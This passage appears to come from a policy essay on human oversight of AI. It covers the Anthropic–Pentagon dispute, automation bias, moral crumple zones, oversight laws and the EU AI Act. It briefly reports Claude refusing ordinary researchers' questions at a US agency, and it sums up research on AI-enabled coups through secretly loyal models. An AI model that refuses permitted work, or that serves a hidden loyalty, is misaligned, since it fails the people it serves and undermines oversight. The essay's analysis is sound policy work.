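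The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. A spokesman quoted by DW said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. So the two sides may have disagreed less about what the military should do than about who had the authority to restrict it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of software that a mission depends on.

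This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. The claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle is weaker. In the California case, no one rebutted the evidence that the company cannot see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after deployment. Anthropic's limits were only terms in a contract, which also means the company might never have learned if the Pentagon broke them. Google's employees saw the same weakness in their own company's deal.

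On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

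The courts have disagreed about the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think this law required malicious intent, but the dissenting judge did. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to Lin's order, this was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

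The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). If that reasoning stands, the law may protect a company that criticises the military but not one that refuses the military's terms.

The dispute is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures, but the Pentagon can keep Anthropic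 out of its own contracts.

### What the refusals changed

The Pentagon found replacements for Claude fairly quickly. Gupta wrote in April that military users had resisted the change and thought recertification could take 12 to 18 months. But by September, Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that Maven had switched months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports him saying that Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

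Anthropic's limits may have partly outlasted its contract. OpenAI, which signed its own deal hours after the government excluded Anthropic, says its contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon has accepted terms like these, it has made a concession it had said it would not make. Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with OpenAI, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

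Anthropic's limits were also narrow. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Gupta cites a Washington Post report that Maven, which ran partly on Claude, suggested targets and ranked them by importance. Neither limit covered this use, because people still approved the strikes. A company can therefore keep its promises about autonomous weapons while its software helps produce more targets than people can properly check.

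One company's refusal also achieves less when others can do the work. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon announced classified AI agreements that covered eight companies. If each company independently had a 50% chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that all eight would refuse would be one in 256. In reality, their decisions affect each other. One refusal may embarrass the others into refusing too, or make the contract more valuable to a company that accepts it.

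### If leaders no longer need people who could refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a leader seize power without the cooperation of many people. Today, a president who wants to close the legislature illegally needs officers to pass on the order, soldiers to block the doors and officials to keep the government running. Any of them might refuse, stall or phone a journalist. If AI systems and robots did this work and obeyed the president, a handful of people controlling the machines might be enough to carry out the plan.

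They describe three ways this could happen. AI systems might be openly loyal to an institution's leaders, like a military robot designed to obey the head of state regardless of the law. A developer might build a secret loyalty into an AI system. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons development or hacking. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about institutions that no longer need people, but in their account nobody has to plan to seize power.

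One objection is that soldiers are an unreliable safeguard. Officers have staged many coups, and the soldiers at My Lai mostly obeyed. A machine that reliably refused to take part in a coup could be safer than a frightened conscript. Davidson and colleagues accept much of this, and recommend that developers and governments build AI systems that follow the law and won't assist a coup. But the people who train and control the machines would then decide what the machines refuse. Soldiers each have their own conscience, so a leader has to win over many of them, whereas one change to a model could affect every copy.

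Another objection is that armed forces will need people for a long time, if only to repair vehicles and deliver fuel. This makes a sudden, fully automated coup less likely in the near future. Partial automation remains a risk, because a plotter may need to replace only the units in the capital or the officials most likely to object. Rival forces, courts and foreign governments could still resist him, although courts need people willing to enforce their rulings.

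The Anthropic case shows that giving machines the power to refuse may be hard. According to Mondaq, the appeals court accepted that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the deployed model. Davidson and colleagues would want military AI to refuse an illegal seizure of power, but a military buyer could see the same training as a risk that the system will fail when soldiers need it. The two aims are compatible if the model refuses only clearly illegal orders. But a model can misjudge what is illegal, and a commander can't argue with it during a battle as he could with a lieutenant.

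### Two ways to follow a wrong recommendation

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two kinds of automation bias that deserve different kinds of blame. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without consulting available evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person has seen the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway.

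If the physician has enough time but never opens the man's file, her bias is weak. Jovchevski and colleagues regard this as negligence, because she should have known better and exposed him to a risk she could have avoided. If she reads the note about the stairs, thinks Friday is too early and still approves it because the software is usually right, her bias is strong. She can't plead ignorance, and they don't think the software's good record is enough of an excuse. That record is a reason to trust the software in general, but the man is entitled to a reason why he in particular should go home on Friday.

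They cite an experiment by Klingbeil and others (2024) as evidence that people do this. Participants saw another player's past behaviour, then decided whether to cooperate with that player. Among those who thought the other player was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did when encouraged by advice labelled as coming from an AI. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

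It is harder to show that deferring is wrong in a particular case. Jovchevski and colleagues' other main example is *Stuck on Suggestions*, in which pathologists abandoned their own assessment for the AI's in 67 cases. The switch replaced a right assessment with a wrong one in 38 cases and a wrong one with a right one in 29. A pathologist who is unsure of her own estimate may reasonably trust a system with a good record, and she can't tell at the time which group her case belongs to. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that low confidence doesn't excuse someone who knows why the system is unreliable in the case at hand. They imagine a loan officer who defers to a score for an applicant with irregular earnings, although he knows that the system's data included too few such people. Their reply is fair for the loan officer, but it doesn't show that all 38 of the pathologists' errors were blameworthy.

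Some errors count as neither kind of bias. For an error to count as bias, Jovchevski and colleagues require that the person could have recognised the contrary evidence with the expertise her role demands and with reasonable time and effort. By this standard, someone who has six minutes is not to blame for missing evidence in a file that takes twenty minutes to read. They apply this to Lavender, the Israeli system whose recommendations officers reportedly approved in about 20 seconds. They argue that if the officers had no time to verify targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias. On that view, more of the responsibility lies with whoever set up the process.

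People may also follow a system they don't trust, to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted tools that predict reoffending but still preferred to use them, because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. They also describe American doctors who worry that departing from a drug-monitoring system's recommendations will get them flagged as overprescribers, in which case they could lose their licences. Better judgement would not help these people much, because they already doubt the system.

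### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

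One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. The operators then reduced the emergency cooling, which made the accident much worse, and much of the blame went to them. They did make a mistake, but the panel's designers had given them misleading information.

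Operators can still be at fault under Elish's argument. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. She had a real chance to prevent the death, so it was fair to hold her responsible. But Uber had also made the testing less safe by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one and disabling the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving.

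A simple test is to ask whether another competent person would have made the same mistake under the same conditions. If nine out of ten physicians with six minutes would also have missed the note about the stairs, disciplining this one won't protect the next patient. But if nine out of ten would have found it, she was probably careless, and holding her responsible may make her and her colleagues more careful.

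What people have to answer for also matters. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka and others in which accountability reduced errors of both commission and omission, but only when participants were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Making them accountable for a separate tracking task did not help. These results fit the finding that pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation made fewer errors. If an insurer holds its physician responsible for closing forty cases a day, the physician may close them all without reviewing them carefully.

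People can also defer to the machine because they risk blame only when they disagree with it. Suppose the physician faces an inquiry whenever she overrides the software and a patient stays too long, but none when she follows it and a patient goes home too soon. This gives her a personal reason to approve Friday even if she thinks it is wrong. To make her more careful, the insurer would have to hold her equally responsible for both mistakes and give her enough time to avoid them.

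Investigators can't divide blame fairly without knowing what the software recommended and what the person saw. When asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used (Hehir, 2026, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*). Without that information, nobody can tell whether an analyst ignored contrary evidence, never looked for it or never had access to it, and the easiest person to blame is whoever approved the strike.

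The physician may not be to blame for missing a note she had no time to read, but she is responsible if she signs a statement that she has reviewed the file. How much we should blame her for signing depends on whether she could have refused. A physician with savings and other job offers has a weaker excuse than one who would lose her visa for refusing, and the manager who set the quota of forty files has a weaker excuse than either.

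## Which arrangements keep professional judgement effective?

Many rules on automated decisions require little more than that a person review each case. A manager who gives a physician forty files to review in four hours could meet such a rule. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents on how people should oversee algorithms that governments use. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input but don't define the word precisely. All of them rely on people being able to tell when to overrule an algorithm, and Green found that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption.

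### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green argues that such rules also do harm. They reassure the public about systems it might otherwise reject, and they give managers somebody to blame. Detroit police, for example, arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The officers had investigated badly, but the chief had left them to catch the errors of a system that, by his own admission, was wrong 96% of the time.

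Courts can also mistake professional discretion for a sufficient safeguard. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, finding that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence. If it does change some, the court still has to decide whether the score is good enough to do so, even when judges keep their discretion.

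He therefore wants agencies to justify a system before they use it. He would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, an agency would publish a report on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A well-tested algorithm could mostly make decisions that need little discretion. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people would decide alone. In the remaining cases people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if experiments showed that it improved their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule that city departments can't use surveillance technology until the council agrees.

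An insurer could run this kind of test cheaply. Its physicians could review 500 old files that an independent panel of doctors has already judged, spending six minutes on each file in one half and twenty minutes on each in the other. That would take about 108 hours, or roughly $11,000 at $100 an hour, plus the panel's time. If the six-minute reviews were no better than the software alone, the insurer could no longer present a physician's signature on such a review as a safeguard.

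Green's claim that people can't use algorithms well may be too pessimistic. He made it before the randomised trial in which a risk score helped child-welfare teams to protect children from injury. That result weakens his claim, but the trial is also the kind of test he wants agencies to run.

Another objection is that delay also harms patients. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI helped find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, so a year's delay in a programme for 100,000 women would leave about 140 cancers undetected for longer. Nobody required the older way of reading mammograms to pass Green's test. It would be fairer to compare a new system with current practice, including its errors, and to allow small trials while the agency collects evidence.

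Tests also go out of date. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring a system after they adopt it, partly because judges' use of risk scores has changed over time. But if a supplier replaces its model every few months, an agency has to keep repeating the test or stay with an older model. His framework also assumes that algorithms follow fixed rules and so can't respond to individual circumstances, which is less true of current AI models.

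Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, accept that overseers may lack time or knowledge and may over-rely on a system. They still think human oversight is worth having as an extra safeguard, because it provides a person whom others can hold to account and who can respond with empathy, as a teacher might on discovering that a failing pupil is caring for siblings at home. Green doesn't want to remove people either. They disagree about whether a system may be used before anyone has shown that human oversight helps. Where a mistake can't be undone, as with a missile strike, Green seems right to require that evidence first.

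### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to make review more effective is to have the reviewer record her own answer before seeing the software's recommendation. She then has to look for evidence herself instead of unconsciously looking for reasons to agree with the software.

Green considers it promising to have people answer before they see the advice, and cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others in which this was one of several designs that reduced over-reliance. The participants, who were recruited online, gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The evidence on professionals is less direct. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* and the West Point cadets all answered before they saw advice, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Answering first clearly doesn't fully protect professionals from over-reliance, but it may still help them,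 since neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately.

The record is useful even when it doesn't change the decision. After a year, the insurer could see which physicians' first answers tended to be better than the software's, and the physicians would have kept practising. Similarly, the US Naval Academy restored lessons in navigating by the stars, which it had dropped in the age of satellite navigation. Officers who can find their position without satellites have a backup and can notice when the electronic system is wrong.

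At twenty minutes each, forty independent judgements would take more than thirteen hours. The physician could make independent judgements on four randomly chosen files a day, but that would use 80 of her 240 minutes and leave less than four and a half minutes for each of the others.

### Offering several options instead of one answer

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, argue that military AI should never offer only one course of action, because people come to treat a single recommendation as authoritative. They want an "option generator" that sets out several choices with their advantages and drawbacks, or just reports facts that people under stress might miss. In 2005, US marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in Haditha, Iraq, after a bomb had killed one of their own. Researchers who studied the incident concluded that the marines had failed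 to notice that a civilian car was riding too high to be full of weapons and explosives. French and Lindsay imagine a system that would have reported that the car wasn't carrying a heavy load, without recommending what to do.

The case for having machines question orders rests on argument rather than a test. It draws some support from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people found it easier to defy an authority once somebody else had questioned it. But soldiers might not react to a machine's question as they would to a rebellious colleague's.

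The options on a list can also all rest on the same mistaken premise. Three options for striking the building in Minab would all have treated the school as a base, although a strike at night would at least have hit empty classrooms. An article in War on the Rocks warns of a "triage trap", in which software decides which options a commander ever sees. Many lists would benefit most from an option to find out more. If the physician's screen offered Friday, next Tuesday with help at home, or a stair test before anyone sets a date, she would think of the stairs even in a hurry. She would also have more to read, though, and could save time by always choosing the first option.

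### Planting errors to measure vigilance

To keep screeners alert, airport software occasionally adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. Screeners therefore see threats more often, which matters because people tend to miss rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and others, volunteers missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A later study found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners.

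The insurer could likewise add one invented file with a wrong date to each physician's queue every day. If one physician caught 12 out of 20 in a month, her true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%, too wide a range to justify disciplining her. But if eleven physicians caught 132 out of 220, the insurer would know that its physicians catch about 60% of such errors, give or take seven percentage points. It could then reduce the caseload and see whether that rate rises.

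Each planted file takes a few minutes away from real patients, and the insurer must ensure that an invented decision never reaches a real person. An insurer could also plant only obvious errors and advertise an excellent catch rate, so someone independent should write the files. Even an honest tester can plant only mistakes she has thought of, so a good score at spotting missing walking tests is little evidence of whether anyone would notice that a patient's wife has broken her wrist.

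### Time, records and pay

The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time. The countdown experiment with pathologists only partly supported this, and guaranteed review time in workplaces is still mainly a proposal. A minimum time for every file would waste time on easy ones, so a cap on the daily caseload seems better. With twenty files in four hours, the physician could spend twenty minutes on eight of them and almost seven on each of the rest.

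The article in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the pace in the Iran war, leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure holds only if one team makes all the decisions, one at a time. Ten equally capable teams would have more than fourteen minutes for each, so the shortage of time is partly due to having too few staff.

Tracking overrides helps only if the organisation also tracks their results. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override, a measure that Green says researchers still need to evaluate. European and British guidance, by contrast, has treated very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that nobody is really deciding. Green thinks this is misguided, because people often make decisions worse when they override. A reviewer could also meet such a standard by overruling the software at random.

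The bail study shows that researchers can track professionals' decisions well enough to separate those who improve on an algorithm from those who don't. It didn't test whether judges would improve if they saw their own results. An organisation that tracks decisions this way should follow up a sample of accepted recommendations as well as the overrides, because the overrides alone won't reveal the errors that professionals accepted.

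Reviewers would have one less reason to hurry if their pay and promotion didn't depend on how many cases they close. The closest evidence is from Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where combining pay for accuracy with feedback helped people reject wrong advice. The participants weren't professionals, and an insurer would find it harder to pay for accuracy because it rarely learns which discharges were right. A flat salary is simpler, but some reviewers might work slowly for no good reason. It also wouldn't help much if the manager who wants the queue cleared still decided whom to promote.

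### What the EU AI Act gives an overseer

The European Union's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, such as those for recruitment or credit. In the current text published by the European Commission, *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. *Article 26* requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

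On paper, the Act gives overseers information and authority, but neither article mentions time for review. A lawyer could argue that nobody can effectively oversee a system in six minutes a case, or that necessary support includes enough time. The employer could reply that Article 26 also preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for not covering organisational oversight or how long oversight should last.

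Article 14 also requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not achieve much, since a plain warning about discriminatory advice had no measurable effect on the hiring and banking professionals in the Commission's own experiment. The most concrete safeguard applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do serious harm.

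These requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but legislators postponed them that summer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and health insurance pricing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

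Systems already in use before those dates are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a lending system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14. The same regulation weakened a separate duty to train staff, so employers now have to take measures to support their staff's learning about AI rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough.

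In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that legislators only postponed the problem instead of fixing it. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could make the same complaint, because the delay did not address review time.

The Act also has large gaps in the cases that matter most here. It excludes systems used only for military purposes. Its health insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing, which doesn't obviously include software that decides when to stop paying for a clinic.

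European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Green warns that an organisation can avoid this restriction by adding a person who rubber-stamps the result. The EU's top court made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The restriction may therefore still apply to the insurer even if a physician approves every date in seconds.

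### What professions require of their members

A professional body can place duties on managers as well as on the person using the system, if the managers are members. In July 2024, the American Bar Association advised lawyers that they must understand the limits of any generative AI they use and check its output as carefully as the task requires. Managing lawyers must set policies and make sure staff are trained. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time she spends checking a draft, so she need not lose income by being careful.

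When someone else employs or pays a lawyer to serve a client, the association's model rules also forbid her to let that person direct her professional judgement. This rule supports her authority, and a client can complain if she gives it up. But the advice sets no minimum time for checking, and a lawyer on a fixed fee still earns more per hour by checking less.

The international code of ethics for accountants comes closer to protecting time. It lists automation bias as a threat to judgement, and since December 2024 it has required accountants to consider whether a technology's output is suitable before they use it. It also forbids them to give in to pressure that would make them breach their duties, such as unrealistic deadlines, or to put such pressure on others. An accountant who sets her staff an impossible quota could therefore be in breach herself, although a junior colleague would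 probably have to report her before anyone found out.

The Brazilian resolution protects doctors' authority to reject an algorithm's advice, but it doesn't guarantee them time to form a view. Medical bodies also have little power over managers who aren't doctors. If the manager who sets a physician's quota trained as an accountant, the accounting profession's rule on deadlines may protect patients better than anything in the physician's code.

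### Setting limits before the system runs

Some people would apply human judgement earlier, before the machine is used. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that simply putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an American aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps her hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy's manual tells pilots to remain "out of the loop" but watch closely. People control the launch beforehand, by testing the aircraft, training the pilots and writing the manual. Kahn thinks armed forces could govern AI in the same way, perhaps better than companies do, because they have so much control over how their members use it.

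Catapult launches suit this approach unusually well because they are much alike and everyone agrees on what counts as success. Strikes on buildings vary far more, and one that goes exactly as planned can still be a terrible mistake.

The article in War on the Rocks recommends that allied governments agree now on which judgements must stay with humans. It describes a British practice in which a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. In its example, forces find an enemy commander in a compound near an important cultural site. A strike would be lawful, but the commander is in secret ceasefire talks, and killing him would almost certainly end them. Limits set six months earlier would permit the strike because there were no talks then. The article also proposes an AI "red team" to challenge every recommendation,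 but the AI would catch this problem only if somebody had told it about the talks.

Limits on automated decisions can still protect people whom a hurried reviewer would miss. For example, a committee of doctors could decide that no hospital stay may end until somebody has recorded that the patient can manage the stairs at home. A patient who lives on the third floor and can't climb the stairs would then keep his bed even if his physician never opened the file. The doctors would be using professional judgement when they made the rule, with enough time and with colleagues to argue with. But the rule wouldn't help a patient who lives on the ground floor and whose wife can't look after him because she has broken her wrist.

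It also matters who sets the limits and who can waive them. A limit does little to restrain the people who set it if they can waive it whenever they are in a hurry. If the accounts of the war in Gaza are right, commanders decided in advance that killing 15 or 20 civilians was acceptable in a strike on one junior militant, and careful analysts could do little about it. Before the strike on Minab, using old records required a senior officer's approval, which officers reportedly gave for the sake of speed.

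An insurer could use limits to free time for judgement. If rules like the one about stairs let the software settle thirty of the physician's forty files, her four hours would be enough to read the other ten in full, at twenty minutes each, and two of the thirty as well. If she picked those two at random, a patient among the thirty whose problem nobody had foreseen would have a one in fifteen chance of having his file read.
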